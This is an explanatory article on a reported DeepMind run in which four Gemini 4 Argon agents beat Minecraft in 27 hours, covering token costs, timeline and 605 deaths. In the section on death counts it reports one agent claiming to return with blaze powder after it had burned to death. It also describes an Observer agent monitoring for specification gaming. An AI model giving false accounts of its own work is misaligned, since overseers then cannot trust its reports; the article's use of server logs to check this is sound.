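# The cost and reliability of DeepMind's Minecraft agents: 605 deaths, $520 in tokens and 27 hours

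## What the agents had to do and how they played

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports that four AI agents beat the video game Minecraft in 27 hours and 14 minutes. The agents wrote 2,783 programs, died 605 times and used about $520 worth of tokens at list price. Tokens are the units of text that AI companies bill for.

The three authors work at Google DeepMind, and all four agents ran on the same Google language model, Gemini 4 Argon. An agent is a language model inside software that carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results to it. A long-horizon agent pursues one goal in this way through many dependent steps, over hours or days. The Minecraft run lasted about 27 hours, from the agents' first program to the death of the game's final boss, the Ender Dragon. For four agents, that is about 109 agent-hours (calculated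 from the reported duration).

Minecraft takes place in a world of cubic blocks, which players dig up, build with and turn into tools. They don't have to do anything else, but killing the dragon opens the way to the closing credits, so players generally count that as beating the game. The agents' goal was to kill the dragon.

### From bare hands to the dragon

A new player starts with an empty inventory and, in the words of the game's official guide, *Spawning and dying*, "just your bare blocky hands". To reach the dragon, the player travels through three regions, called dimensions: the Overworld, the Nether and the End.

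1. In the Overworld, an ordinary landscape of forests, caves and seas, the player punches trees for wood and makes a wooden pickaxe. Wood is hard enough to mine stone, and a stone pickaxe can mine iron ore. Smelted iron makes armor, a sword and a bucket.
2. The player builds a doorway of obsidian, a rock that forms where water meets lava, and lights it. This is the portal to the Nether.
3. In the Nether, a cavern world full of lava, the player finds a fortress and kills blazes, flying monsters that throw fire. Blazes drop rods.
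4. The player collects ender pearls, usually by killing tall black creatures called endermen, and combines each pearl with powder from a blaze rod to make an eye of ender.
5. Back in the Overworld, the player throws eyes into the air and follows the direction in which they fly to a buried stronghold. The stronghold contains a portal frame with twelve sockets, and an eye in every socket opens the way to the End.
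6. The End is an island floating in empty space. Ten crystals stand on tall pillars around it and heal the dragon until the player destroys them. Then the player has to kill the dragon.

Most of these steps depend on the one before, so a player without a blaze rod is stuck, however good they are at fighting dragons. According to the Minecraft Wiki, which players write, each socket has a one-in-ten chance of already holding an eye when the world forms. A player therefore needs an average of 10.8 eyes to fill the twelve sockets (a calculation from that chance), and more in practice, because eyes sometimes break when thrown.

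The agents began in a randomly generated world that nobody had scouted for a nearby fortress or stronghold. People trying for fast times often scout first.

### What a death costs

The agents played in survival mode, where a player has 20 points of health and dies when they run out. Death has milder consequences than most real-world failures. According to the Minecraft Wiki, the player reappears beside the last bed they slept in, or at their original starting point if they have no bed, usually with an empty inventory. Only the separate Hardcore mode ends a player's game at the first death.

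When a player dies, everything they were carrying falls to the ground and disappears after five minutes, or 6,000 game ticks. The countdown runs only while the game has that part of the world loaded, according to *how long take items despawn minecraft 1 19 update* on the gaming site Sportskeeda. A server generally loads the areas around its players, so if a player dies alone far from home, the countdown may pause until somebody comes back. If a teammate is still nearby, the countdown continues, but the teammate can pick the items up.

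Sometimes there is nothing left to pick up. Dropped items have so little health that the slightest damage destroys them, according to wiki.ronlab.site's *Item (entity)*. Lava destroys most items, and any that fall off the End's island into the void are lost.

How much a death sets a player back depends heavily on where it happens. A player who dies near their bed with a few wooden tools loses a minute or two. Beds explode in the End instead of setting a respawn point, so a player who dies there wakes up in the Overworld without armor and has to travel back to the stronghold. The world does not reset, though, so the portal stays open and any crystals the player destroyed are still gone.

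### What Easy difficulty changes

Minecraft has four difficulty settings: Peaceful, Easy, Normal and Hard. Easy is effectively the lowest on which the agents could have completed the route above. Blazes do not appear on Peaceful, so players cannot get the blaze rods they need to make eyes of ender. They could enter the End only if a portal generated with all twelve eyes already in place, which has odds of one in a trillion, according to the Minecraft Wiki.

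On Easy, a monster's hit does half its Normal damage plus one point, and never more than on Normal. The extra point means that the discount is small for weak monsters and large for dangerous ones. These are the wiki's figures for one hit on a player with 20 points of health:

| Attack | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zombie | 2.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Blaze, at close range | 4 | 6 | 9 |
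| Enderman | 4.5 | 7 | 10.5 |
| Ender Dragon, direct attack | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| Creeper explosion, right beside the player | 22.5 | 43 | 64.5 |

The dragon kills a player without armor in four direct hits on Easy and two on Normal. These counts are calculated from the table and ignore healing. The difficulty setting barely matters against a zombie. A creeper, which walks up to players and blows itself up, can kill an unarmored player outright on Easy, Normal or Hard. Falls, lava and the void are as deadly on Easy as on Hard.

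Hunger is the other familiar difference between difficulty levels. On Easy, a player who runs out of food loses health only down to 10 points. Faldor and colleagues rightly list this among the limits of their result, but starvation kills only on Hard. On Normal it stops at one point of health, which leaves the player alive but easy for a zombie to kill.

Minecraft also gets harder as a world ages, which matters for a run as long as this one. The game calculates a "regional difficulty" from the world's age, the phase of the moon and the time players have spent in an area, then converts it into a number between 0 and 1. That number is 0 while regional difficulty is below 2, and above that it is (regional difficulty − 2) / 2, up to the maximum of 1. As it rises, monsters become more likely to appear in armor and with enchanted weapons.

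On Normal, regional difficulty can reach 4, and the contribution from the world's age peaks after 63 in-game days, or 21 hours of play at the usual 20 minutes per day. A 27-hour run on Normal would have passed that peak about six hours before it ended. On Easy, regional difficulty never exceeds 1.5 and the second number stays at zero however long the players take, so playing slowly did not expose the agents to better-armed monsters. This probably made less difference in the End, since endermen do not wear armor.

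### Playing by writing programs

The agents never touched a keyboard or mouse, and did not need to look at a picture of the game. They played through Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library that lets a program control a Minecraft player. Each agent had one player and repeated the same cycle:

1. The model reads its instructions and what has happened so far, and writes a piece of JavaScript.
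2. The software runs that program through Mineflayer, and the player moves, digs, crafts or fights accordingly.
3. Text comes back: whatever the program printed, or an error message if it failed.
4. The model reads the text and writes the next program.

In an invented example, an agent that needs iron writes a program to find the nearest iron ore, walk there, dig it up and print the number of pieces collected. The program prints zero. The agent checks its inventory, finds that its pickaxe is wooden, and writes its next program to make a stone one.

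The totals work out at about 25 programs per agent-hour, or one every two minutes and twenty seconds for each agent (calculated from the reported figures). While a program runs, its code determines what the player does moment to moment, so if the agent did not include a rule for retreating at low health, the player does not retreat. A human player can change course in the middle of an action, but the agents had to foresee trouble when they wrote the code or find out about it afterwards from the text they got back.

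Mineflayer handles the basic mechanics. Its documentation, PrismarineJS's *Mineflayer*, lists movement, digging, building, crafting, attacking, inventory management and chat among its features. It also lists third-party add-ons for close combat, aiming bows and eating automatically. The agents had none of these add-ons. They got the standard library and one pathfinding plugin, and wrote the rest themselves.

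That one plugin, however, handles much of the work of moving around. According to the page *mineflayer pathfinder* on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, it uses A*, a standard search method that explores possible moves in order of estimated total effort until it finds an efficient route to the goal. Once a program names a destination, the plugin can swim, avoid creatures, break blocks that are in the way, place blocks to cross a gap, and work out a new route when the surroundings change. Human players do all this by eye, and it takes up much of their time.

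### What the agents could see that people cannot

The agents could find blocks that a human player would not be able to see. A Minecraft server sends each connected player's computer the contents of the surrounding area, including solid rock, and the ordinary game draws only what would be visible. Mineflayer gives programs the underlying data, so an agent could ask for the nearest diamond ore and get the coordinates of a block buried deep in a hillside. According to the documentation, the search takes milliseconds. On many public servers, a person using a tool like this would be banned for cheating.

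The advantage is limited because the server sends data only for the area around the player. Even with Mineflayer, the agents couldn't see a fortress a thousand blocks away, so they had to go and look for it, as any other player would.

Faldor and colleagues say that the agents could also read the internal state of the dragon in the End. The game moves the dragon through phases, such as circling, charging and perching, and sends the current phase to every connected computer. A person has to guess the phase from how the dragon flies.

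Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder. The result is therefore evidence about the agents' planning, programming and coordination, but very little evidence about whether they could have found their way around by sight.

### What the agents were told, and what they already knew

The researchers gave the agents general instructions for working on any task and a one-paragraph objective to defeat the Ender Dragon. They didn't provide advice about the game, a sequence of practice tasks, a library of ready-made skills or a route. Nobody assigned roles, so the agents had to arrange any division of work among themselves, such as one mining while another looked for food.

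The agents did not start from scratch. Faldor and colleagues say that Gemini 4 Argon knows a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer from its training data. Players have been writing guides to the game for well over a decade, and Mineflayer's documentation and example programs are public. The agents didn't have to discover that blazes drop rods, but they did have to turn such knowledge into working code in a particular world with monsters around. An unfamiliar game would be a different test, and Faldor and colleagues make no claim about one.

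Faldor and colleagues hosted the agents on dedicated cloud machines, where they had their usual programming tools. Each program that an agent ran inside the game, however, could control only that agent's character, and could not start other processes on the machine or write files. None of these programs used a server command. Server commands can give a player any item, move them anywhere or change the difficulty, and a single one could have made most of the 27 hours unnecessary.

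### Tokens, context and memory

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often parts of words. In each model call, the software sends the model some text, called the context, and the model returns its output. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the software has to resend any history the agent needs, such as what it did five minutes ago.

This makes long tasks more expensive than they might seem. Suppose every step adds 1,000 tokens to an agent's history. After 100 steps the history is 100,000 tokens long, but the calls have sent 5,050,000 tokens in total, because the first call sent 1,000, the second 2,000 and so on. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

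A context cache partly offsets this cost. The provider stores input that the model has already processed and charges less when the software sends it again. Most of an agent's context is the same from one step to the next, so the discount can apply to most of what it sends, which makes a considerable difference to the bill for the run.

Caching doesn't increase the amount of text a model can take in at once, and a day of programs and error messages will eventually exceed that limit. Compaction replaces the agent's long working history with a shorter summary, and the agent continues from there. The agent loses anything the summary omits from its context, possibly including why it stopped trying something that did not work.

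The agents therefore also kept notes. Each had a private memory, and the team had a shared memory that every agent could read and that survived compaction. For quicker exchanges, they used the game's chat, as human players do. Chat works for a call for help, but the stronghold's coordinates belong in the shared memory, because a teammate that read them only in chat may lose them at its next compaction.

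### The Observer and the record of the run

A fifth agent, the Observer, followed the whole session without playing. It reported on the run and watched for cheating and for specification gaming, which means meeting a goal's literal terms while defeating its purpose. Faldor and colleagues call it an independent witness. It was independent in that it had no player, but it was another instance of Gemini 4 Argon. If the model misjudges what counts as cheating, all five agents probably do too.

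The researchers also checked a sample of the logs by hand. Neither they nor the Observer found any cheating. The researchers could watch the game on a live dashboard and pause or stop it at any time, but they report that they never needed to intervene.

The limits on the in-game programs and the researchers' complete records both seem like better protection against cheating than the Observer was. The server logged the game's events, including deaths. The researchers also stored every program the agents ran and every message they sent, and counted the model's input and output tokens. In principle, someone with access could recount the deaths, recalculate the cost and read the code that was running when a player walked into lava.

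The paper doesn't link to a public copy of the logs, so in practice only someone at Google DeepMind could check its totals and descriptions against the logged events.

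## How $520 follows from the token counts

Faldor and colleagues estimated the $520 by multiplying the tokens that the four players used by Google's list prices, rather than taking it from an invoice. They published enough of the numbers for anyone to repeat the calculation.

They report that the players made roughly 24,000 model calls up to the dragon's death. These calls used about 1.35 billion input tokens, 91% of them from the context cache, and generated about 16 million output tokens.

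Google charges a different price for new input, cached input and output. The price list, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, gives these rates for Gemini 4 Argon through November 30, 2026. The paper reports only the total, so the amount on each line is a calculation:

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New input (9%) | 121.5 million | $2.00 | $243 |
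| Cached input (91%) | 1,228.5 million | $0.10 | $123 |
| Output | 16 million | $10.00 | $160 |
| Total | | | $526 |

Rounding in the published token counts is enough to explain the $6 gap between this total and the reported "about $520". Any counts that round to the published ones would give a bill between $507 and $545. Most of that uncertainty comes from the cache share, because a change of half a percentage point moves the total by about $13.

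The 16 million output tokens include 4 million thinking tokens, which the model generates while working out what to do. Google bills these at the output price, so they account for $40 of the $160. Adding them to the 16 million would count them twice and give a total of $566, which is too far above $520 to be a rounding difference.

Google charges for a model call whether or not the resulting program does anything useful in the game. The $520 therefore includes the cost of every program that crashed and of all the work the agents had to redo after their 605 deaths.

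### Why there was so much more input than output

The players' calls averaged about 56,000 input tokens and about 670 output tokens, a ratio of about 84 to 1 (calculated from the reported totals).

Most of the 56,000 tokens in an average call had been sent before, because each call resends the agent's history, even if the only new information is a program's output of "0 iron ore found". About 51,000 of those tokens came from the cache, and about 5,000 were charged as new.

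At the introductory price, the average call cost about 2.2 cents: 1 cent for new input, 0.5 cents for cached input and 0.7 cents for output. *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026) gives a cost of about 9 cents for what it describes as a typical coding-agent call, with 20,000 tokens of input and 5,000 of output. The Minecraft agents' average call had nearly three times as much input but cost about a quarter as much, because most of its input was cached and its output was short.

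The agents also averaged between eight and nine model calls for each program they ran in the game. They had a shell, a file editor and their notes to work with, and an agent generally needs another call each time it uses a tool and reads the result. The paper doesn't break the calls down, so we can't tell how much of the $520 went on writing Minecraft code and how much on other work.

### What the cache saved

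Without the cache, all 1.35 billion input tokens would have cost $2 per million, or $2,700. Adding $160 for output brings the total to $2,860, more than five times the $520 estimate.

Even with the cache, new input was the largest item on the bill. It made up only 9% of the input but cost twice as much as the other 91%. Small changes in the cache share therefore make a large difference. These are calculated totals for the same number of tokens at the introductory price:

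| Share of input from the cache | Total cost |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | $2,860 |
| 50% | $1,578 |
| 75% | $936 |
| 91% (the run) | $526 |
| 95% | $423 |

A report that gives an agent's total input tokens but not the share read from cache omits the most important number for estimating cost. From the totals alone, a reader could estimate the cost of this run at anywhere from about $300 to $2,860.

Argon's discount on cached input is also unusually large. Cached input costs 5% of the normal input price, compared with 10% for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro on Google Cloud. At 10%, the run would have cost about $649.

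According to Google's developer documentation, caching happens automatically on Gemini 2.5 and newer models. A request is more likely to get the discount if it begins with the same text as a recent request. This suits an agent because its history grows at the end while the beginning stays the same.

Compaction interrupts the pattern because the next call begins differently, and the model has to process the summary as new input. A long pause between calls can have a similar effect if the stored text expires. Faldor and colleagues don't say how much of the input counted as new was old text that had missed the cache.

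### Compaction also kept the bill down

Compaction costs a little each time, but a run of this length would have been far more expensive without it.

Each agent made about 6,000 calls. Excluding thinking tokens, the model generated an average of 500 tokens per call, or about 3 million tokens per agent. Faisal gives Argon's limit as 1,048,576 tokens for input, thinking and answer together. Each agent's output was almost three times that limit, not counting the text that came back from the game.

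Suppose there had been no limit, and the software had sent each agent's complete history every time. The four agents would have needed at least 36 billion tokens of input, about 27 times as many as they used. Even if every one of those tokens had come from the cache, the input would have cost $3,600. (This is a rough calculation, and a low one, since it ignores the text from the game.)

The average call was 56,000 tokens, about 5% of Argon's limit, which suggests that the software compacted each agent's history long before it had to.

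### The price doubled on December 1

Since December 1, 2026, Google Cloud has charged twice the introductory price: $4 per million tokens of input, $0.20 for cached input and $20 for output. The same tokens would now cost about $1,040.

The increase was expected. Radar Digital's *Google releases Gemini 4 Argon and announces API price increase* (2026) covered it on October 14, and Faldor and colleagues gave both prices in their paper. Google Cloud's price list also describes the introductory price as a promotion that returned 50% of a customer's net spending as credits, so in that sense $520 was the discounted price of $1,040 worth of tokens.

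The paper contains four dollar figures:

| | Introductory price | Standard price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four players, up to the dragon's death | $520 | $1,040 |
| Whole session, with the Observer and the day after the win | $810 | $1,620 |

The cost of the run has caused some confusion in the press. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* gave $520. A report that gives $1,040 does not contradict it, because both figures are for the same tokens at different prices.

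Miranda (2026), in *Gemini 4 logra lo imposible y termina 'Minecraft' sin ayuda humana*, wrote that the game had used about 1.35 billion input tokens, equivalent to about $1,620 at the standard rate. This is a mistake, because the token count covers the four players up to the win, while the $1,620 covers the whole session. The matching figure is $1,040, so his is more than 50% too high.

### Pricing another run

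The same method works for other agents, provided that somebody kept the token counts:

1. Add up the input, cached input and output tokens over all the successful calls. Google's models report these counts with each response, and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Models now support implicit caching* names the field for cached input, `cached_content_token_count`. Google doesn't normally charge for requests that return an error, so failed attempts should stay out of the total.
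2. Subtract the cached input from the total input to get the new input.
3. Check whether the output count already includes thinking tokens. If it doesn't, and the provider charges for them as output, add them.
4. Multiply each count by its price on the date of the run, for the type of service used.
5. Add any separate fees.

The type of service in step 4 can change the result considerably. On Google Cloud, Argon costs 10% more through a regional endpoint than through the global one. Priority service costs 80% more than standard, which would bring the Minecraft run to about $1,870 at current prices. Batch and flex processing cost half the standard price, which would bring it to about $520. But batch processing is meant for jobs that can wait, so an agent that needs each answer before its next step would progress very slowly.

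A fair cost estimate for a run on Gemini 3.1 Pro requires the length of each request as well as the total token counts, because the model costs twice as much per input token when a request contains more than 200,000 tokens. Argon's list price is the same at every request length.

Separate fees are easier to miss:

- Developers can set up a cache by hand instead of relying on the automatic one. In that case they also pay for the time it spends in storage, according to Google's *Context caching*. For the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google currently lists a storage price of $0.50 per million tokens per hour.
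- On Gemini 4 Neon, another model in the family, Google Cloud will charge for writing to the cache as well as reading from it from January 12, 2027.
- Google Cloud includes 5,000 web searches a month and then charges $14 per thousand.

None of these seems to have added much to the Minecraft bill. The three lines of the basic sum already account for the reported total. The agents also had a web search tool, but Faldor and colleagues found no web source in the programs or the chat.

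At Neon's prices, the Minecraft agents' tokens would cost about $790 instead of $1,050 (both calculated from the rounded counts). This doesn't tell us what a run with Neon would have cost, because Neon would have written different programs and made different mistakes. It might have needed twice as many calls, or never killed the dragon.

### What the $520 leaves out

Some of the missing costs are also token costs. At the introductory price, the whole session cost $290 more than the run. The extra $290 covers the Observer's work throughout and everything the players did in the day after the win.

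Faldor and colleagues don't divide the $290 any further, but their program counts allow a guess. The players ran only 56 programs after the dragon died. At the run's average cost per program, those would come to about $10, leaving $280 for the Observer. The split is uncertain because players can use plenty of tokens without running a program. If it is roughly right, having one agent watch and report on the other four increased the token bill by about half. Anyone who wants the same supervision on their own task would need to include that cost.

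The $520 also leaves out the computers. Each of the five agents had its own cloud machine, and the game needed a server. The paper doesn't give their sizes or prices, but they were probably a small expense. Six machines running for about 27 hours use about 163 machine-hours, which would cost about $33 at an assumed 20 cents an hour.

Staff time probably cost much more than the tokens. People had to connect the agent to Minecraft, write the instructions, set up the logging and the dashboard, and check a sample of the logs. Faldor and colleagues don't report how many hours this took. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour (again an assumption), two weeks of preparation would cost $8,000, almost eight times the current price of the tokens.

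Developing the coding agent and training Gemini 4 Argon also cost money. Google DeepMind uses both for many other things, so there is no obvious way to decide how much of that cost to assign to a game of Minecraft.

Faldor and colleagues say that this was the first launch they tried, so the $520 does not leave out spending on earlier failed runs. The expected cost of a win also depends on how often the agents would succeed, which a single run cannot establish.

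### Which cost to use

The list price is the most useful measure for comparing one agent's run with another's, because it is roughly what an outside customer would pay for the same tokens, and anyone with the counts can check it. The comparison is only fair if the prices come from the same period and cover the same things. Comparing this run's $520 with another agent's undiscounted bill would make the Minecraft agents appear to cost half as much as they do.

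The list price is a poor guide to what Google spent on chips and electricity to serve the model, and Faldor and colleagues say that their figures do not represent that cost. Google doubled its price from one day to the next, and there is no reason to think that its own costs doubled overnight. An assessor would need the serving cost, which only Google has the data to calculate, to judge whether Google could profitably sell work like this or whether the current prices are likely to last.

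An organization deciding whether to give agents a long task needs to know the full project cost, including preparation, machines, supervision and checking. Tokens may well be one of the smaller items if the task is run only once. If the same task is run a thousand times, preparation adds little to the cost of each run, which is then mostly tokens and whatever checking people still have to do.

### Cost per program and per hour

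Dividing the reported totals by the amount of work gives these unit costs:

| | Introductory price | Standard price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per model call | $0.02 | $0.04 |
| Per program | $0.19 | $0.37 |
| Per agent-hour | $4.80 | $9.50 |
| Per hour for the team of four | $19 | $38 |

The 19 cents per program also covers a share of the planning, note-taking, chat and debugging, so using Argon only to write one short piece of JavaScript would cost less.

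Google charges for tokens, not time, so the hourly figure is not directly comparable to a wage. A program that walks a character across the map for ten minutes uses no tokens while it runs. The agents averaged one call every 16 seconds, and an agent that spent less time waiting for its programs to finish could make more calls in an hour and cost more.

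## Where the 27 hours went

The agents spent half of the run reaching the End and the other half in it. Faldor and colleagues list thirteen steps, with the time at which the first of the four agents reached each one. Subtracting each time from the next gives the last column:

| Step | First reached | Time since previous step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stone tools | 0h06 | 6 min |
| Iron tools | 0h14 | 8 min |
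| Bucket | 0h14 | under 1 min |
| Flint and steel, to light the portal | 1h04 | 50 min |
| Nether portal | 1h42 | 38 min |
| Nether fortress | 2h57 | 1h15 |
| Ender pearls | 3h06 | 9 min |
| Blaze rods | 4h17 | 1h11 |
| Eyes of ender | 10h43 | 6h26 |
| Stronghold | 13h17 | 2h34 |
| The End | 13h33 | 16 min |
| All ten crystals destroyed | 26h34 | 13h01 |
| Ender Dragon killed | 27h14 | 40 min |

The team completed the first eight steps in 4 hours and 17 minutes, less than a sixth of the run. Two slow stretches took up about three quarters of it:

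- Getting from the first blaze rods to the first eyes of ender took 6 hours and 26 minutes, or 24% of the run.
- Killing the dragon, once the first agent had entered the End, took 13 hours and 41 minutes, or 50%.

Everything else took about seven hours.

Making an eye of ender takes seconds once a player has a pearl and some blaze powder. By about 5h30, the agents had stored 15 pearls in a chest they all used, more than enough for the portal's 12 sockets. So for the last five hours of the first slow stretch, the missing ingredient was blaze powder, some of which the agents lost on the way home.

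In the second stretch, the agents spent most of the 13 hours listed for the crystals fighting a dragon that the crystals kept healing. They then destroyed all ten crystals in about 4 hours and 40 minutes.

If the agents used tokens at a steady rate, their time in the End accounted for about $260 of the $520 spent at the introductory price. Faldor and colleagues don't give token counts for each stage, so this is only a rough estimate.

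### Reading the gaps in the table

The gaps don't show how much work each step took, because the four agents worked at the same time. After the team reached the Nether, one agent found the fortress and its blazes while the other three hunted endermen. The first pearl came nine minutes after the fortress, but the three agents had started hunting before the fortress was found.

A step also counts as reached as soon as one agent has one of the items. The team got its first pearl at 3h06 but needed over two more hours to collect 15.

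The 2 hours and 34 minutes before the stronghold went to a very quick task and a slow one. The quick task was locating the stronghold. One agent threw an eye of ender from each of two places, recorded the direction each one flew, and calculated where the two lines crossed. It had an answer at 10h46, three minutes after the team threw its first eyes, and this was only 43 blocks from the portal room.

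The crossing point was about 1,300 blocks from the team's village, about five minutes' walk on open ground. The agents were much better at working out where to go than at arriving with everything they needed, and they took another two and a half hours to get twelve eyes there and into the portal frame.

### How much of the time the agents were playing

Each agent spent about 40% of its time running programs and the rest reading results, thinking and writing the next program. Across the team, that makes about 44 agent-hours of running programs and 65 agent-hours of everything else.

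Faldor and colleagues report that the median program ran for 33.5 seconds. They don't report the mean, but it can be calculated from their other figures. Forty percent of the run's 108.9 agent-hours is 43.6 hours, or about 157,000 seconds, and dividing that by 2,783 programs gives a mean of about 56 seconds.

The mean is well above the median because some programs ran much longer than the rest. The shorter half took at most 30% of the total running time, so the longer half must have averaged at least 79 seconds. By default, the software that ran the programs stopped waiting for a result after 60 seconds, but the agents could choose a different limit. Given these averages, they must have set a longer one for many programs.

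Each agent started a program every 141 seconds on average, with about 85 seconds between the end of one program and the start of the next.

Over the whole run, an agent called the model once every 16 seconds on average. If agents made these calls only when no program was running, each made one about every ten seconds during that time.

The game kept running during an 85-second gap between programs, and the character usually stood where the last program had left it while monsters moved and night fell. Some code did continue between programs, such as a loop the agents wrote to keep a character afloat in water, so the 40% figure slightly understates how much of the time code was controlling the characters.

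Even if a faster model had eliminated the time between programs, running the same programs in the same order would still have taken about 11 hours. To finish sooner, the agents would have needed better programs or fewer of them. A faster model might have needed fewer, since its characters would have spent less time standing idle near monsters.

### What the clock includes

The clock started with the agents' first program, so it leaves out any time they spent reading their instructions beforehand.

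The run's total time includes six game server restarts, which paused the world for about 20 minutes in total. Without those pauses, the run lasted about 26 hours and 54 minutes. At 20 minutes per in-game day, that comes to 81 days, which matches the figure Faldor and colleagues report.

The server saved the world every five minutes and went back to the latest save after a failure, so each restart could also erase up to five minutes of play. In the worst case, the six restarts added 20 minutes of waiting and 30 minutes of repeated work, about 3% of the run, so unreliable infrastructure does not explain why the agents took so long.

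Some game records leave out interruptions. Guinness World Records' *Fastest Any% Glitchless completion of Minecraft* gives a 2022 record of 1 minute and 49 seconds on the game's own clock, in a world chosen in advance. The whole attempt took 2 minutes and 6 seconds. The choice of clock makes a large difference in an attempt that short, but changes the agents' result by only about 1%.

### Comparing the run with ordinary players

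Faldor and colleagues mention that people take a median of 45 hours to finish Minecraft's main story, according to HowLongToBeat, a website that collects players' completion times. They also mention the speedrunning record in a randomly generated world, which is under seven minutes. The agents' 27 hours is about 60% of the median and about 245 times the record. Neither comparison is a fair test of the agents against people.

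The 45 hours is one typical player's time, while the four agents played for a combined 109 hours, about 2.4 times as long. Their 27 hours of clock time alone makes them look more efficient than the player. Somebody waiting for the result would care about the 27 hours, but somebody paying for the work would care more about the 109.

Four players should finish sooner than one, but probably not four times sooner. They can gather food, iron and pearls at the same time, but they can't throw an eye of ender until one of them has brought back blaze powder.

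Unlike people, the agents also played without a break. Someone who plays for two hours every evening needs more than three weeks to reach 45 hours, so the agents' advantage is much larger in calendar time than in hours played.

The 45-hour figure has its own problems. HowLongToBeat relies on players to submit their times and choose one of three categories, according to The Ringer's *Why no one knows how long video games are*. "Main Story" is for people who do only what's needed to complete the narrative. Minecraft doesn't really have a narrative, so players have to decide for themselves what the category means.

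Many of the players who submitted completion times probably built a house, planted crops or explored caves for fun before they went to fight the dragon. Their times include everything they did before finishing, so they may be much longer than the players needed. They may also have played on different difficulty settings, or with friends. People who gave up have no completion time to submit.

The site's founder told The Ringer that the fastest players tend to submit first, and that averages become reliable after about 15 submissions. This early bias shouldn't matter much for a game as popular as Minecraft. A bigger problem is that people play the game in different ways, which more submissions won't change.

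Expert players take 20 to 30 minutes to find a diamond, an early step, and novices take longer, according to Scientific American. The agents had diamonds within two hours, but Faldor and colleagues don't say exactly when the agents found the first one. The agents could also locate ore through solid rock, so even an exact time would not be directly comparable with a human player's.

### Comparing the run with speedrunners

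The current random-seed record is 6 minutes and 39.8 seconds. The Norwegian player Skycrab set it on July 27, 2026.

The first run under seven minutes was a year earlier. Rhubarb (2025) reported in *The RSG speedrunning record is broken with the world's first sub-7-minute time* that a player called Lowkey had finished in 6 minutes and 50 seconds, after others had spent more than a year trying to beat the previous record. A second player got under seven minutes in February 2026. Sphere News said the top times on the leaderboard need great skill and extraordinary luck.

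Speedrunners get lucky partly by making many attempts. They generate one random world after another and abandon those that don't look promising, so a record is the best result from a very large number of starts. The agents played the first world they got and kept going whatever happened. A speedrunner's average time, including abandoned attempts, would be a better comparison than the record.

The agents played version 1.20.4 of the game, whereas the current speedrunning record is for versions 1.16 to 1.19. Most runners choose 1.16.1, in which trading gold with creatures called piglins yields more ender pearls.

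Speedruns are more useful for showing which parts of the game slowed the agents down. This table compares their run with two fast human runs from August and September 2026. The human times come from PaceMan's *8:34 Completion by Geegeeboy_25* (2026) and PaceMan's *8:31 Completion by takachaaaaaaan* (2026), and the percentages are calculated from the times:

| Stage | The agents | Geegeeboy_25 | takachaaaaaaan |
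| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start to the Nether | 1h42 (6%) | 1m18s (15%) | 1m33s (18%) |
| The Nether to the End | 11h51 (44%) | 6m09s (72%) | 6m07s (72%) |
| In the End | 13h41 (50%) | 1m07s (13%) | 0m51s (10%) |
| Total | 27h14 | 8m34s | 8m31s |

The agents took a little over 100 times as long as these two expert players to reach the End. Once there, they took more than 700 times as long as one player to fight the dragon, and more than 900 times as long as the other.

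Part of that difference comes from the method. Speedrunners usually kill the dragon by exploding beds near it. They often need fewer than seven beds, and they don't have to destroy all ten crystals first. The agents destroyed every crystal, which took more than four and a half hours even after they had worked out how.

Researchers could easily measure a fairer human baseline by timing teams of four ordinary players in new worlds on Easy difficulty, with killing the dragon as their only goal. Faldor and colleagues did not do this. Four experienced players who went straight for the dragon would probably need far less than 27 hours, but a team of beginners could well take longer.

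## What the 605 deaths were

The four agents died 605 times in those 27 hours. Monsters caused most of the deaths, and the Ender Dragon caused 69, or 11%. These rates are calculated from the reported totals:

| Measure | Rate |
| --- | --- |
| Deaths per hour, whole team | 22 |
| Deaths per agent-hour | 5.6 |
| Average time between one agent's deaths | 11 minutes |
| Programs per death | 4.6 |

On average, each character died almost twice per in-game day. That was bad in some ways, but some of the deaths were deliberate, many probably did very little harm, and some of the team's worst failures caused no deaths.

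### How the server counted

When a player dies, Minecraft sends everyone on the server a short message about how it happened, according to Ronlab's *Death messages*. The server also logs each death, and Faldor and colleagues took the total and the causes from that log.

The log is a much better source than the agents' own accounts. One agent reported coming back with twelve blaze powder one second after it had burned to death carrying it. The team sent only 229 chat messages during the run, so a count based on the chat would almost certainly have missed most of the deaths.

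The total covers deaths up to the dragon's defeat and excludes the day the agents spent in the world afterwards. It may include a few deaths from the minutes of play erased by the six server restarts, since the log would normally keep them. At the average death rate, there would be at most about 11 of these.

A more serious limitation is that the log gives only the immediate cause of death. Starvation can't kill a player on Easy, but hunger could have contributed to many of the deaths, because players recover health naturally only when their food level is at least 18 out of 20, according to the Minecraft Wiki. On Easy, a zombie needs eight hits to kill an unarmored player at full health, but only four if hunger has reduced the player to 10 health points. The log would list the zombie as the cause of death in both cases, although the second player's real mistake was not eating.

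The cause of death also doesn't show whether the agent was controlling its character at the time. The agents had programs running for only about 40% of the run. If the characters were equally likely to die at any moment, about 360 of the deaths happened while no program was running. The true number could be very different, because a character standing still is safer in a shelter than in a Nether fortress.

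Researchers with the records could match the time of each death to the programs to see whether the agents died while a program was running or between programs, while they were thinking. If most deaths came between programs, the agents needed to think faster or find shelter first. If most came during programs, the agents were writing bad code for fighting and moving around.

### Monsters and the dragon

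The dragon killed the agents 69 times. If monsters caused most of the 605 deaths, they caused at least 303. Even if that total includes the dragon's kills, other monsters caused at least 234 deaths, more than three times as many as the dragon.

The dragon caused 11% of all deaths, but this understates the danger because the agents only met it in the second half of the run. Over those 13 hours and 41 minutes, it killed an agent about every 12 minutes. If the team's overall death rate was the same in both halves, about 300 deaths came after the first agent entered the End, and the dragon caused 23% of them.

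Players can also die in the dragon fight without the dragon touching them. The End is full of endermen, players can easily fall from bridges and pillars, and crystals explode when punched. An assessor counting the fight's deaths should include every death in the End, whatever the cause.

### Deaths the agents chose

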